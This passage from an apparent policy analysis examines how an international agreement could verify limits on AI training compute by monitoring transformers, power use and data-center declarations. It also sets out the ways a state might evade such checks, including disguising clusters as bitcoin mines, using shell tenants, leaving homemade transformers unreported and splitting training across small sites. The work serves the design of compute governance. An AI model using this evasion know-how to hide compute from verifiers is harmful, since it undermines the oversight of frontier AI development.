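Scher and colleagues propose inspecting such sites. They suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center, and their timetable also covers desalination plants. This is practical for industries with few very large sites, such as aluminum smelting.

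Verifiers could also compare a factory's power use with its output. Making a metric ton of aluminum takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so a 300 MW smelter should produce about 188,000 tons a year. If it diverted 30 MW, it would produce about 19,000 tons less. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have used a similar method to look for exaggeration in China's reported growth, comparing it with the country's energy consumption.

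Comparing a plant's electricity use with its output works well for aluminum, because electricity use per ton is well known and the product is easy to weigh, but it works badly for a chemical plant that makes dozens of products. An owner could blame a 10 percent gap on old equipment, so verifiers would still need to enter the plant. A state could also put a cluster at a power station, where some of the electricity never reaches an outside meter. Verifiers would then have to compare the station's fuel use with the power it sold.

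### False declarations of use

Verifiers may find a site's equipment and still believe a false account of what the site does. Siemens accepted its customer's written promise about the turbines that later appeared in Crimea. A data center's owner could just as easily declare that an AI cluster is a bitcoin mine or an ordinary cloud facility.

Bitcoin mining is the easier claim to check. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders can confirm a miner's results quickly and with near certainty. A mine's expected earnings are also predictable. At 20 joules per trillion attempts, a 50 MW mine makes about 2.5 quintillion attempts a second. If miners worldwide make 1,000 quintillion a second, the mine's share is 0.25 percent, or about 1.1 bitcoins a day before fees. If it earned half as much, its owner would have to explain what the rest of the power was used for. The owner could buy mining capacity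 elsewhere and claim the results as the mine's own, but this would cost money and leave payments for an auditor to find.

An ordinary cloud data center has no such measurable product. Inspectors would have to look at the servers, and Scher and Thiergart argue that they would then be checking for AI chips anyway. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared activity makes sense for the organization. An AI company that claimed to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

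The owner might also report everything truthfully except who the customer is. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips in Thailand, accessed through cloud services. Transformer records for such a site would correctly name the building and its owner but not the company training the model. The model rule therefore asks owners to declare their largest tenants, though a tenant can use a shell company too.

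Military sites would be even harder to cover, because governments will refuse to describe some of them. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI on secret material. Negotiators might allow each country a fixed number of megawatts at uninspected sites. But 100 MW is enough to run 62,500 H100s, which could perform about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A safe allowance would probably be too small for the military.

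### Homemade equipment

A state that makes its own transformers could leave some out of its reports. It could make a few extra units among hundreds of legitimate ones in an ordinary factory, whereas a violator who wants to make chips would need a secret factory that verifiers might find.

Verifiers could put cameras in the factories' test bays, as the IAEA did in Iran's centrifuge workshops. They could also choose installed transformers at random, read the nameplates and check that the maker had reported each one. If 5 percent of a country's transformers were unreported, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

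The method is good at catching careless or widespread underreporting, but a violator needs only a few unreported units. If 3 units out of 3,000 were missing from the reports, a sample of 60 would include one of them only about 6 percent of the time. The real chance would be lower, because inspectors can sample only the substations they know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. A rule on electrical equipment would have the same gap, which would matter most in China, which needs few foreign suppliers. The rule would be more reliable in countries that import their equipment, because the exporters' reports would come from a different government.

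### Training split across many small sites

A violator could also keep every site below the threshold. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each of 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, well below the model rule's 20 MW, but together they draw about 120 MW. How serious this is depends on how well developers can train one model across distant sites.

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after almost every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, a January 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reported that one such method cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold while keeping similar quality. The models tested had billions of parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

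Companies now train large models across sites as well. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network that allows its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training job. These examples show that distance is no longer a barrier for enormous, publicly announced sites with very fast links between them. They don't show that small sites with ordinary connections could train models as effectively.

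The best evidence about slow connections comes from projects that train over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives about 5×10²³ FLOP. That is roughly eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a similar project from late 2024 with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. It is also half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

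A training run split across small sites therefore looks feasible near 10²⁴ FLOP, but these examples don't show that it is feasible at 10²⁶. A government could probably do it more easily than the internet projects, because it could lay private fiber between its sites. As *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out, it would still need more chips than it would for a centralized run. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the pessimistic case, in which decentralized training loses very little efficiency and verification must therefore cover small data centers too.

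Lowering the threshold to 5 MW would bring all 20 sites under the rule, but also many more innocent ones. Going by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, in addition to hospitals, hotels and cold stores with similar loads. False alarms could easily rise from 40 to several hundred.

The rule could instead add up related purchases. American banks must combine a customer's cash transactions on the same day and report them if the total exceeds $10,000, which keeps customers from avoiding a report by making several small deposits. Scher and Thiergart mention that researchers call the equivalent tactic in AI "structured training". The model rule adds up one buyer's orders over a year to catch purchases split in this way. A violator could still avoid the rule by using 20 unconnected companies, or by renting space in buildings that already had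 enough power.

Splitting a run across sites also gives verifiers more chances to find part of it. If they had an independent 20 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would find at least one almost 99 percent of the time. At 5 percent per site, they would do so 64 percent of the time. But the chance of finding a small site in an ordinary building may be much lower than 5 percent, and a state would probably conceal all 20 in the same way, so if verifiers missed one, they might miss the others too. People are a more promising source of evidence. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could still work when a violator uses many small clusters, because each one needs people to build and run it.

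### Costs to hospitals, utilities and factories

Most organizations affected by the rule would have nothing to do with AI. The model rule would leave out nearly all hospitals, since even a large one usually draws 10 MW or less and its emergency generators are well below 10 MW each. At a 5 MW threshold, the largest hospitals would have to file declarations, and some would be inspected. A hospital would have good reason to object to inspectors looking in every room, including patient areas.

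The paperwork would be cheap compared with the equipment. For example, if a declaration took 40 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, it would cost each site $3,000, or $6 million in total for 2,000 sites and $90 million for 30,000. If an inspection cost $50,000, inspecting 40 false alarms would cost $2 million and inspecting 600 would cost $30 million. The rule would still be affordable if the real costs were several times higher.

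Delaying equipment would do more harm than adding paperwork. When a storm destroys a transformer, a utility must replace it immediately, and Iraq's experience under sanctions showed that requiring officials to approve electrical equipment can delay repairs. The model rule requires only notice, so no shipment would wait for permission. Utilities could report emergency replacements after installing them.

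Utilities would worry more about secrecy, because a complete register of substations would help a saboteur. Harack and colleagues describe a tool that could reduce this risk, the cryptographic commitment, which is a short string of characters that a one-way algorithm computes from private data. Publishing the string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later sees the data can use the string to check that the owner hasn't changed it. A utility could file one string per substation and disclose only the records that inspectors picked at random.

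Makers and owners could use the same idea to match their reports. Each would compute a string from the transformer's serial number and a secret code in the sales contract. Matching strings would show the verifier that both had reported the same unit, without revealing where it was. The verifier would ask for an address only when a string had no match. This would help keep the map of the grid secret, but it would not stop a maker and an owner from agreeing to leave out the same unit, or an owner from committing to a false record.

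Most false alarms would come from factories, often the same ones each year, because a plant with a steady load this year will have one next year. Verifiers could keep a list of sites they had cleared and return only if the equipment or power use changed, which would spare most factories after the first year. But a cleared factory would then be an attractive place to hide a cluster, so verifiers would also need to revisit a few at random.
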